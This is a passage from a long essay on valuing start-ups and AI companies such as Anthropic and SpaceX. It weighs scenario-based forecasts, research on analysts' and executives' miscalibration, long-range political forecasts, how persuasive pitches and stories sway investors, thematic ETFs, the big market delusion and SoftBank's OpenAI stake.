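Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks the analysts' calculations add nothing. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) calculates that a company valued at 25 times its yearly profit has to earn $56 billion a year to be worth $1.4 trillion, which means $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. He accepts that Anthropic might reach this or go far beyond it, but argues that no evidence lets anyone "attach meaningful probabilities to these outcomes today".

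His arithmetic understates how much Anthropic must grow, because it leaves out the return investors expect while they wait. An investor who wants 10% a year for ten years needs the company to be worth $3.6 trillion at the end. At the same multiple and margin, that would require about $730 billion in revenue.

Phalippou doubts Anthropic's market share and profit margin at least as much as the size of its market. In March 2026, the best AI models from four companies scored within 22 points of one another, at around 1,500, on a public ranking. He notes that users can export the information Claude has stored about them and take it to a rival. Anthropic has also committed about $901 billion to computing and infrastructure, roughly half of it to be spent by the end of 2030, so chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers may keep much of the profit. He thinks valuation can be rigorous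 in private equity, where a buyer has a business plan and a date for selling, and can later compare the result with the plan.

The objection does little to justify SpaceX's offer price, because on Morningstar's figures every probability up to about 80% leads to the same decision. It matters more for Anthropic, whose offer price was close to the value of Damodaran's middle case, so small changes in the odds reverse the decision. With 25% each on his best and worst cases, the company is worth $1.37 trillion and an investor should decline to pay $1.5 trillion. With 30% on the best case and 15% on the worst, it is worth about $1.52 trillion and she should buy. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these two sets of probabilities.

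Phalippou values Anthropic at "under $1 billion" without giving a model. If he means this literally, it also implies a probability. Someone who thinks Anthropic will be worth either $1.48 trillion or nothing would have to give success less than one chance in 1,480 to value it below $1 billion. Evidence too thin to support a 50% chance is also too thin to support a 0.07% chance. His argument supports a wide range of values, or not investing at all, but not a value near zero.

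Damodaran agrees that nobody knows what is coming. In August he wrote that anyone who claims conviction about the future of AI is either ignorant or arrogant. But contrary to Phalippou, he concludes that each investor should work out the value of her own story. He called his Anthropic figure "my (but not the) IPO valuation" and invited readers to choose other paths. When he valued SpaceX, he wrote that it was not his place to change the mind of someone who thought it worth $3 trillion or half a trillion.

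His tolerance has limits, because investors in different companies are counting on the same customers. He put the total price of the companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he considered probably conservative. To justify that price with a 20% profit margin, the industry would need revenue of $5 trillion a year in ten years, or more than $8 trillion a year if it takes 15 years. In June he had expected the whole market to reach $3–4 trillion. Each company's story may be plausible on its own, but by his estimate they can't all come true. He calls this problem the big market delusion.

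## Whether scenario forecasts are accurate

Nobody can check the 7% chance Morningstar gives its best SpaceX scenario, or Damodaran's revenue forecast for Anthropic, until the 2030s. But researchers have been able to check the accuracy of scenarios for listed companies, which banks have published for almost twenty years, and of some political forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s. They have studied forecasts of market size much less.

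### Bear, base and bull at Morgan Stanley

Analysts at investment banks usually publish a single target price for a share, the price they expect it to reach within about a year. In January 2007, Morgan Stanley began requiring its analysts to also publish values for a bear case, a base case and a bull case. According to *The Risk-Reward Framework at Morgan Stanley Research*, a Harvard teaching case, the bank wanted them to concentrate on the critical uncertainties investors were arguing about.

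Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?*, used the reports from 2007 to 2010 to test whether the analysts knew how uncertain their valuations were. They measured the spread, which is the gap between the bull and bear values divided by their midpoint. In an example from Joos's slides, the bull value is 190 and the bear value is 95, so the spread is 95/142.5, or 67%.

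Analysts gave wider spreads to companies with riskier businesses. When the spread was wide, the company's results tended to change more over the next year, and the analyst's valuation tended to miss by more in either direction. So the analysts had some idea of how wrong they could be, and they judged this better after the financial crisis. Lopsided ranges predicted lopsided valuation errors, but Joos and colleagues found no link between lopsided ranges and later changes in the business.

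Joos's summary for general readers, *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts* (INSEAD Knowledge), says that scenarios make forecasts more accurate and less optimistic. But an analyst can know which of her estimates are least certain and still set them all too high, and the summary also reports that the base cases stayed too optimistic throughout the study.

In a second study, a working paper titled *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Piotroski and Joos (2015) looked for that optimism in the position of the target price between the bear and bull values, which they called tilt. Suppose two shares both trade at $100, with a target of $120 and a bear value of $60. If the first has a bull value of $180, its target is halfway up the range. If the second has a bull value of $130, its target is 86% of the way up. Targets close to the bull value were associated with worse returns and larger disappointments,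 even when two analysts forecast the same rise. Tilt predicted nothing when analysts expected the price to fall.

The working paper did not settle whether the analysts were biased or were responding sensibly to lopsided risks. In the published version, Joos and Piotroski (2017) concluded that tilt seemed to reflect optimism. An investor who distrusts an analyst's target can therefore still learn from the scenarios how much has to go right for the company to reach it.

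Neither spread nor tilt works well for the car-battery company. The company is worth $1 million today in the smallest market and $148 million in the largest, a spread of 197%. The spread can't exceed 200%, and any start-up that might be worth almost nothing will come close to that limit, so the spread can't separate risky start-ups from very risky ones. Tilt can make an overly optimistic forecast look cautious. The probability-weighted value of $18.4 million is only 12% of the way up the range. If the investor had wrongly doubled her probability for the largest market to 20%, her value would have been $33 million, still only 22% of the way up.

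### Whether writing scenarios improves the estimate

In *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, Hashim and Strong compared analysts who published bull and bear values with analysts who didn't. They used reports on US shares from 2008 and 2009, matched the two kinds of report on similar companies, and controlled for lasting differences between analysts and between companies. They estimated that the error in the target price would have been 23.7% higher without the bull and bear values.

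That is a useful reduction in a large error. Hashim and Strong cite earlier research on almost 500,000 target prices for US shares from 2000 to 2009, in which the average error was 45%. If reports without scenarios had an average error of that size, adding scenarios would cut it to about 36%.

Some of the analysts gave each scenario a probability and used the weighted average as their target, as the investor does with the car-battery company. Others published a base case, a better case and a worse case. Hashim and Strong grouped the two together, so the gain in accuracy could come from the averaging or from having to think about what could go wrong. Analysts were more likely to include scenarios for young, small, loss-making and heavily indebted companies, which is encouraging for someone who values start-ups. But all of these companies had a share price, which gave the analysts a starting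 point and showed within a year whether their targets were right.

Analysts also listen to how managers talk. *Looking under the hood* (Bochkay and Joos, 2017, an early draft) matched 4,336 Morgan Stanley reports with the companies' calls about quarterly results. The more positive the language on the call, the narrower the analyst's spread. Only extreme words, such as "terrible", affected the spread. In periods of high economic uncertainty, the analysts gave tone more weight and their spreads matched later errors better, so the tone was informative. Managers of listed companies know that investors can soon check what they say against the next quarter's figures. The founder of the car-battery company faces no such check for years, so an investor has less reason to narrow her range because of a confident pitch.

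### Ranges that are too narrow

If a forecaster is well calibrated, the ranges she is 80% sure of contain the result about 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examines more than 13,300 such ranges, which senior finance executives gave for US stock market returns in surveys over ten years. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

The finance chiefs' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns covered 42.2 points, according to McGraw Hill's textbook summary *Overconfident CFOs*. If returns follow a bell curve, ranges that narrow would catch only about 34% of them even when correctly centered, so the width accounts for nearly all of the failure. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this with 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The central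 forecasts were unbiased, but the ranges were far too narrow.

The executives were worst calibrated when markets were most uncertain, even though they lowered the bottom of their ranges then. Those who were overconfident about the stock market were similarly overconfident about their own companies, which they presumably knew better than anyone. Unlike an investor sizing a new market, the executives could look up decades of stock market returns and learn within a year how each forecast had turned out.

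A range that is too narrow mainly makes an ordinary share look less risky than it is, but for a new market it can also make the average too low, because markets can grow many times over but can't shrink below zero. Suppose an investor thinks a market is as likely to be above $1 billion a year as below it, and is 80% sure it will be between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. Suppose also that the logarithm of the market's size follows a bell curve, and that on this logarithmic scale her range is too narrow by a factor of about 2.9, the same as the finance chiefs'.

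| | Her range | Range 2.9 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | $0.5–2 billion | $0.13–7.5 billion |
| Average market | $1.2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Chance of more than $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 7% |

The middle of the distribution hasn't moved, but the average market size has tripled. The probability of an outcome she had practically ruled out is now about equal to the break-even probability for the car-battery company. Underestimating the chance of a very large market is one way that careful people turn down companies such as Shopify.

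But she can't just widen every range by a factor of 2.9. That factor comes from one group of people forecasting one quantity, and nobody knows the right factor for markets that don't exist yet. Widening would also raise the value of every hopeless pitch, and because of the optimizer's curse, she would then tend to choose the ones whose ranges she had widened too far. The finance chiefs' record is a reason to question a range of $0.5–2 billion, but it doesn't show what the range should be.

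### Forecasts for ten years and more

Many old forecasts about the distant future are too vague to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found this to be a frequent problem. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if governments stop measuring the quantity. One forecast that can be checked, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. But population is relatively easy to forecast because it changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

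The psychologist Philip Tetlock had a better test because he had collected probabilities. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether national borders would change. Some forecasters studied the subject professionally, and the others were well-informed people from neighbouring fields.

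Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | Always say "no change" | Always give the actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
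|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The second column is hard to beat because it uses the share of events that happened, which no one could have known beforehand. The forecasters beat it on both subjects, even 25 years ahead. At that range, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. Expertise made no difference on borders, where the experts gave only 37% to the changes that happened.

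In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues took up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that a country needs a few well-understood things to build a bomb, including the technology and leaders who want it badly enough to face sanctions, whereas borders change for many unconnected local reasons. The two trends behind the car-battery market seem to differ in the same way. The spread of electric cars depends heavily on a few measurable things, such as battery prices, while the decision to let households sell power depends on each region's politics. If so, the investor should trust an expert's 40% estimate for the first more than an expert's 25% estimate for the second.

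The forecasters' reasoning looks a lot like a story. In 1997, one forecaster explained a set of forecasts by saying that many states could build a nuclear bomb but powerful forces held them back, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Unlike the believer in home power, this forecaster attached dates and probabilities, so others could check the story.

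Writing down the probability of each step also helps, because different estimates can produce the same total. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one forecaster who gave North Korea a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of going nuclear if it did, and another who gave it 90% and 20%. Both arrive at 18%, although at least one of them badly misunderstood the country. Similarly, an investor who gives electric cars a 25% chance of spreading quickly, and regulators a 40% chance of then doing what the largest market requires, puts the chance of that market at 10%, as does one who gives 40% and 25%. If electric cars do spread quickly, the first should raise that estimate to 40% and the second to 25%.

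Another check uses time. If the chance of an event is the same every year, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T,

where f is the yearly chance. A 10% chance within ten years then implies about 5% within five years and 23% within 25. Many people instead judge that a country is aggressive, say, and give nearly the same probability however long the period. An investor who says 10% for all three periods has probably judged how friendly regulators are, without thinking about how long they might take.

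### How precise a probability can be

The political forecasts were well calibrated by most standards. For both subjects, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 0.002, so the typical gap was four or five percentage points. Some of that gap is due to chance, because few of the events happened. Still, an error of 4.5 points changes the car-battery company's value by nearly $7 million. The investor's 10% estimate is only 2.3 points above the break-even probability, so she could be as well calibrated as Tetlock's forecasters and still make the wrong decision at $15 million.

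The study also can't show which forecasters are good at estimating small probabilities, because it let people answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought an event had less than about a 5% chance had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, the company could be valued only at $3.7 million or $18.4 million.

By the usual statistical standards, an investor needs the outcomes of about 150 independent forecasts to tell whether events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time or 5%. The average venture firm considers about 400 companies a year, so it could write down that many forecasts in months if it included companies it turned down. It would then have to wait ten years for the outcomes, and forecasts that depend on the same trend would count as far fewer than 150 independent ones.

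Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their groups were small, and the forecasters completed the nuclear questions in about an hour. The researchers also chose the countries, leaving out ones such as Iceland, and an easier or harder list would have produced different scores. The scores reflect only one of the ways events could have gone. The experts gave Iran an average 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and it didn't. If it had, and its neighbours had followed, the experts' lead would have disappeared.

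### Market-size forecasts

Tests of published market-size forecasts against later sales are hard to find. A company's total addressable market is an upper limit with no date, so no later sales figure can prove it wrong. Companies also choose this number themselves, whereas US regulators strictly limit what a company going public can project about its own revenue or profit, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *IPO Disclosures Are Ripe for Reform* points out. SpaceX could therefore state a $28.5 trillion market in its prospectus with less legal risk than forecasting its 2030 sales would have carried.

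The nearest evidence is about profit targets rather than market sizes. In *Finding an Alternative Path*, Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues (2025) studied companies that avoid formal forecasts in their prospectuses for fear of lawsuits, and instead give investors long-term targets for costs and profits in presentations before the listing. When a company gave more targets, its share price moved more around the listing, and rose more. According to the researchers' summary, *Finding an Alternative Disclosure Path* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), falling short made no difference to returns until the first annual report. After that, companies that missed their profit targets by more had lower returns. Investors had apparently believed the targets and given the companies time to reach them. They may treat market sizes the same way, though this is a guess, and market sizes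 are even harder for them to check.

The remaining evidence is individual cases, and the best-known ones are all forecasts that were too low. McKinsey's 1980 forecast for mobile phones was too low by a factor of about 120, Bessemer's best case for Shopify by a factor of more than 100, and Damodaran's first forecast of spending through Uber by a factor of nine. These cases don't show the size of the typical error, because people go back to the forecasts for companies that became enormous, while the forecasts for companies that closed are usually lost.

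A fair test would start with pitch documents from one year, including those of companies that never raised money, and record how each defined its market and for what date. Ten years later, someone would have to measure the same markets by the same definitions. Venture firms already have the documents, but most don't analyse even their own past investments quantitatively. A market's definition can also easily change in the meantime, as happened with the market for Uber's services.

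### Who gets funded when the range is visible

Even an accurate range can hurt the person who presents it. In *Financial projections in innovation selection*, Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2022) studied how companies choose among their own new projects. They compared pitches that gave only a normal case with pitches that added a best and a worst case, and varied how far apart those cases were. The projects included both improvements for existing customers and new products for new markets.

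Van der Stede, one of the researchers, explains that adding scenarios made decision-makers more likely to choose a project, especially one for a new market. Decision-makers know that a project in a new market could go badly, so a team that shows only the normal case looks incompetent or evasive. But they preferred narrow ranges to wide ones, even for new markets. A wide range made the team look unprepared, and the worst case made the project look riskier. One executive said that people shown a good and a bad case "will only see the negative".

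Van der Stede recommends that companies help their teams present narrower ranges, partly because wide ones may lead companies to reject promising projects. This is reasonable when a range is wide because the team was lazy, since research on customers and costs can justify a narrower one. But the experiments measured which projects people chose, not whether the narrower ranges were right or the chosen projects did better. The finance chiefs' ranges were already much too narrow. If teams learn that narrow ranges win approval, they will narrow their ranges whether or not they know more.

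The founder of the car-battery company could follow this advice by showing markets of $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The pitch would look more competent than one with a range from $0.2 billion to $30 billion. But the average market would be $2.25 billion and the company would be worth about $11 million, so an investor who averages scenarios should decline to pay $15 million. The narrower range leaves out the market that accounted for 81% of the original average.

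## Whether good stories make good investments

Company teams that present narrow forecast ranges win approval more easily, whether or not their forecasts are better. A persuasive story could mislead an investor in the same way. It predicts good returns only if the qualities that persuade her are more common in companies that do well and the price she pays doesn't cancel that advantage.

### What people remember a day later

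Investors often decide days or weeks after a pitch, so what they remember matters. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann tested memory using imaginary products in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024). They use "story" to mean an account of a single case, which is narrower than an account of how the future will unfold.

In the main experiment, 985 participants each considered three products and guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive. For one product they read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they read about a single review, with a few sentences on what had happened to the customer, such as a restaurant guest who got stale-looking fish from a rude waiter. They learned nothing about the third. They guessed again a day later, and accurate guesses could win them $30. The table gives the average change in their estimates,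 in percentage points, in the direction the evidence pointed.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Change straight after reading | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Change one day later | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Remembered what kind of information it was and which way it pointed | 27% | 61% |

The statistics had slightly more effect at first, but within a day their effect had fallen by 73%, while that of the stories had fallen by about a third. Only 7% of people could repeat the statistic correctly. The gap widened when Graeber and colleagues raised the number of products from one to three and then to six, because people confuse one set of figures with another more easily than one story with another. Partners at a venture firm that considers 400 companies a year have far more figures to confuse.

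Slow forgetting isn't a mistake in itself, because a single review is real evidence. A day later, people who had read a story were closer to the estimate the evidence justified than people who had read a statistic. Slow forgetting becomes a problem when a story and a statistic disagree. Suppose a founder describes one delighted household, but a survey of households is discouraging. If the two effects add up, the investor is 2 points more pessimistic on the day of the pitch than before seeing either, and 7 points more optimistic the day after, without having learned anything new. This is only an illustration, since no participant saw both kinds of evidence about one product, but it is a good reason to write down a probability on the day of the pitch.

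Stories also influence people somewhat even when they know the stories are irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people estimated the share of analysts who thought well of an imaginary company, starting from 50%. They saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leaders. The researchers then told some of them that the verdict was about a different company, so the right answer was 50% again. Their estimates stayed an average of 1.3 points away from 50% if they had seen only the verdict, and 4.2 points away if they had also read the reasons.

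The difference was about the same when people knew from the start that the verdict was about another company. It nearly vanished when Musolff and colleagues replaced the glowing or damning reasons with neutral ones. People were also more confident after a false story than after a false verdict alone. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

Moving from 50% to 54.2% multiplies the odds by 1.18. Suppose a story that an investor knew to be false had the same effect on her odds for the largest car-battery market. Her probability would rise from 7% to 8.2% and her valuation from $14 million to $15.7 million, so she would buy at $15 million instead of declining. Paid volunteers judging invented companies may be easier to sway than professionals, who have money at stake and more practice. But a good pitch may have a larger effect than the experiment's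 stories, which were short and dull by comparison.

### Pitches that win funding

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected 1,139 videos that founders recorded between 2010 and 2019 to apply to Y Combinator and four other accelerators, which invest a small standard sum in many start-ups and advise them. Half of the videos lasted 68 seconds or less. Software rated the founders' expressions ten times a second, along with their tone of voice and choice of words, and Hu and Ma combined the ratings into one score for how positive, warm and passionate each pitch was. When human raters judged which of two videos was more positive, the software agreed with them 89.5% of the time.

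Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. The effect remained after Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education and experience. Founders who talked more about their own ability did worse.

Among the companies that the accelerators funded, those with enthusiastic founders had fewer employees by July 2019, were less likely to have raised further venture money and were more likely to have closed. Hu and Ma think that accelerators accept weaker businesses from enthusiastic founders. They don't conclude that enthusiasm harms a company. Suppose an accelerator marks each business out of 10, adds up to 5 marks for enthusiasm and funds every applicant who totals at least 10. A founder with no enthusiasm needs 10 marks for the business, while the most enthusiastic founder needs only 5. Among the funded companies, those with dull pitches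 would then be better businesses on average.

An experiment with 102 master's students at Yale, who had all taken a course on start-up finance, suggests why this happens. Each student watched ten of the videos, chose which companies to back and estimated their chances, earning points for good choices. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, the students rated the company's chance of survival about 2 percentage points higher, although its actual chance was about 12 percentage points lower. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the bias to such mistaken beliefs and the rest to a preference for enthusiastic people.

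The accelerators chose worse companies. Overpaying can't explain these results, because accelerators offer every company in a group the same terms. But the study measures how founders delivered their pitches, and an investor may love a story about home power stations even if the founder delivers it badly. The study also provides little evidence about rare, enormous successes, because few of the companies had been sold or listed by 2019. In a rougher check, Hu and Ma found a negative or unclear link between enthusiasm and being among the companies with the most funding or staff.

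### Gut feeling and statistical models

Huang and Pearce (2015) report more encouraging evidence about judgement without numbers in *Managing the Unknowable*, a study of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. They interviewed experienced angels, tested in an experiment whether angels decide the way they say they do, and then tracked the investments of another group. The angels did look at business plans, but when the plan and their feeling about the founder disagreed, they went with the feeling. Their assessments of founders predicted which companies would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

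Angels are right to try to predict which few investments will be very profitable. Huang and Pearce cite an estimate that even the best angels lose money on more than half of their investments, and that 7% of investments supply three-quarters of the returns. Huang told the journalist Michael Blanding (2018) that gut feeling allows angels to back companies that would otherwise seem too risky.

The two studies can both be right. Hu and Ma measured reactions to about a minute of video, while Huang and Pearce measured the considered opinion of people who had judged founders for years. An angel who has seen hundreds of founders may notice something real that a student would mistake for charm. But angels with poor instincts tend to lose their money and stop, so the experienced ones are partly those whose instincts happened to work. Four years is also a short time to judge companies that often take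 six to eight years to reach a sale. However, Huang and Pearce mention a study of companies that listed their shares in 2004, which found that the companies' products had mostly stayed the same since they were young, while many of their managers had changed. This suggests it is safer to bet on the business than on the founder.

For *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022), Diag Davenport trained an algorithm on data about more than 16,000 start-ups and compared its predictions with early-stage investors' choices. Using only information available to investors at the time, the algorithm predicted that about half of their investments would earn less than easily available alternatives. Davenport suspects that investors rely too heavily on founders' backgrounds.

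Victor Lyonnet and Léa Stern reached a similar result with French records, which include companies that never received venture money. In *Venture Capital (Mis)allocation in the Age of AI* (2022), they found that venture investors passed over some companies that were predictably good and backed others that were predictably poor. The investors favored founders who resembled the most successful ones, such as highly educated men in Paris. These traits did predict success, but investors gave them too much weight. The blogger bhauth similarly complains that investors look for stock characters.

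A model learns from past companies, so it is probably least reliable for companies that depend on a new trend, which is where investors most need help. For example, it could not have learned from earlier start-ups how regulators will treat households that sell power.

### Funds built around a theme

Researchers can measure what investors earn when they buy listed shares because of a popular story. Exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, are funds whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. The early ones held the whole market and charged low fees. Many later ones hold the shares of one industry or theme and charge more.

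Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, found that specialized funds lose about 30% over their first five years, after adjusting for risk. An investor with $10,000 in such a fund ends up roughly $3,000 behind one who held shares with similar risks. The loss occurs because the shares in the funds are already overvalued when the funds open, not because of high fees.

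CXO Advisory's *Evolution of Broad-based and Specialized ETFs* summarizes an early draft, which covered 1,080 funds that held US shares between 1993 and 2019. Specialized funds fell short by 3.1% a year, adjusted for risk, while broad funds came out about even. Fund companies tended to open specialized funds after the theme had peaked, because they want to sell what people are already excited about, and by then the excitement has raised the prices.

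The themes may have been sound. But paying $100 for shares worth $70 is justified only if the companies become 43% more valuable than a sensible forecast would suggest, so it isn't enough for the theme to turn out as expected.

### The big market delusion

A popular story can also make a whole group of companies too expensive, even when each investor's bet is plausible on its own. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, describe how a large new market attracts founders and venture investors, who are overconfident about their chances of winning it. Each company's price reflects its own backers' confidence, and nobody checks whether all the prices can be right together. Eventually the prices fall. The paper's examples are online shopping in the 1990s, online advertising and cannabis.

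Suppose 20 equally good companies compete for a market that will make one of them worth $100 billion and the rest worth nothing. Leaving discounting aside, each has a 5% chance of winning and is worth $5 billion. If each company's investors think its chance is 10%, they will pay $10 billion for it, and investors will pay $200 billion in total for companies that are together worth $100 billion. A 10% estimate doesn't sound reckless for any one company, but the 20 estimates add up to 200% when they should add up to 100%. An investor who averages scenarios for one company at a time will miss this, because she never needs to estimate the chances of the company's rivals.

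Overconfidence and regret make investors more likely to pay too much for a good story. In excessreturnspod's *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, Damodaran says that founders and venture investors both have to be overconfident to do what they do. He adds that people remember Amazon's success as obvious, although it wasn't in 1999, and regret missing it. They then pay too much for the next candidate, such as SpaceX at $2 trillion.

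Damodaran tests for the delusion by calculating how much revenue a company would need to justify its market value, as he did for Anthropic. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, he compares the revenue that Nvidia and Eli Lilly would need with the size of their markets. For a group of rivals, he adds up the required revenues and compares the total with the size of the whole market.

Damodaran tested online advertising more often than any other market. Damodaran (2013) optimistically estimated that companies would spend $303 billion on it in 2023, assuming that all advertising grew by 4% a year and the online share doubled from about 20% to 40%. Around that time, he debated an analyst who expected Twitter to reach $45 billion in revenue, when the whole online advertising market was $120 billion. In NYU Stern's *Prof. Aswath Damodaran is interviewed about valuations of startups* (2014), he recalls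 asking the analyst who would lose if Twitter won. Even under the optimistic estimate for 2023, Twitter would have needed 15% of all online advertising spending to reach that revenue.

In the work behind *The Macro Delusion* (2015), Damodaran then added up the 2025 advertising revenue implied by the share prices of listed companies that depended on online advertising. The total was about $523 billion. If all advertising grew by 5% a year and half of it moved online, the online market would be only about $466 billion, leaving nothing for companies that had not yet listed.

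The later figures support only part of Damodaran's argument. In 2023, Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, together earned about $370 billion from advertising, according to their annual reports. That is more than his optimistic estimate for all companies worldwide combined. The adding-up test depends on its estimate of the market, and this one was too low, as was his first estimate for Uber. Twitter's revenue, however, was about $5 billion in 2021, its last full year as a listed company, or a ninth of what the analyst had forecast. Someone who bought shares in all the companies would have done well because of Google and Facebook, but someone who bought only Twitter because they expected online advertising to be huge would have chosen the wrong company despite being right about the market.

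In 2026, Damodaran's total for the companies selling AI was again larger than the market he expected. The advertising case suggests that this is more reliable as a warning about most of the companies than as a forecast for the group.

### SoftBank's Vision Fund

Critics of investors who follow stories often cite SoftBank. The investor on bhauth's battery call defended SoftBank's approach. SoftBank opened its first Vision Fund in 2017 with nearly $100 billion, far more than any venture fund before it. SoftBank and the fund put more than $10 billion into WeWork, which went bankrupt in November 2023. In the year to March 2023, the Vision Funds lost about $32 billion as technology companies fell in value.

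SoftBank then made a much larger bet on a single story. According to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), it put another $30 billion into OpenAI in 2026 through its second Vision Fund, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company. OpenAI has to be worth about $500 billion for SoftBank to get its money back.

In May, 每经网 put SoftBank's gain on OpenAI at $45 billion. If that gain still stands, the stake is worth about $110 billion, or 1.7 times its cost, and the gain is several times what SoftBank lost on WeWork. But the gain is unrealized. It depends on what other investors will pay for OpenAI shares, and many of them believe the same story about AI.

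SoftBank's results have been weaker since. It lost 1.12 trillion yen (about $7.1 billion) between July and September, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). This was its first quarterly loss in almost two years, and analysts had expected a profit of 129 billion yen. It lost about 768 billion yen over the half-year, although sales rose 13.3%, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银上半财年由盈转亏，OpenAI累计投资达646亿美元* (2026). On 20 November, SoftBank's shares fell as much as 16.58% as Asian technology shares fell, EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) reports. These figures cover the whole group, so they are only a rough guide to its venture investments.

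SoftBank's investments in WeWork and OpenAI don't prove much about whether good stories make good investments. Venture investors expect many failures, so WeWork alone doesn't show that the approach is bad. OpenAI's success could be luck, and SoftBank hasn't yet turned its stake into cash. SoftBank also borrowed for part of the OpenAI investment, using bonds it sold in September to pay the October instalment, and it must repay its lenders whether or not the story comes true. Hundreds of small investments would be better evidence of whether following stories is profitable than one of this size.

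### When a popular story helps itself come true

Defenders of stories have a good reply to the evidence on prices. A buyer who overpays for a true story has misjudged the price, and she could have avoided the mistake by asking how much the business would have to earn to justify what she paid. Thematic funds lose money because they buy whatever fits the theme at the going price, and the same theme could have been a good investment at a lower price.

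They also argue that a popular story helps to make itself true, because investors fund the companies that fit it and skilled people join them. Damodaran himself calls the overpricing of big markets a feature of markets rather than a bug. In the earlier example, a popular story raised the car-battery company's value from $4.6 million to $18.4 million by making later funding easier to get. An investor could therefore reasonably pay up to four times as much for a company with a popular story. But if popularity raises the price from $4 million to $25 million, the unpopular company is the better investment, because it is worth 15% more than its price while the popular one is worth 26% less.

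Popularity also attracts competitors. Suppose that while investors ignore an idea, five start-ups work on it, and there is a 50% chance that one of them succeeds, so each has a 10% chance. Once the idea is fashionable, 20 well-funded start-ups work on it, and the chance that one succeeds rises to 90%, but each has only a 4.5% chance. As in this invented example, money can make a story much more likely to come true while making each company that fits it a worse bet.

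Hu and Ma's data on very young companies give little support to the argument that persuasive founders attract money and staff that help their companies succeed. After the accelerator, companies with persuasive founders raised less money and grew more slowly than those with less persuasive founders. The argument also offers little support for buying thematic funds, because when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers and not directly to the companies.

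When a popular story helps a company raise money cheaply and hire good staff, the people who owned shares before the story became popular gain most, because the company can raise money by selling a smaller stake. Later investors pay for that advantage through a higher share price. To get it cheaply, an investor has to buy while most others still dislike the story, which is also when the company is most likely to run out of money.
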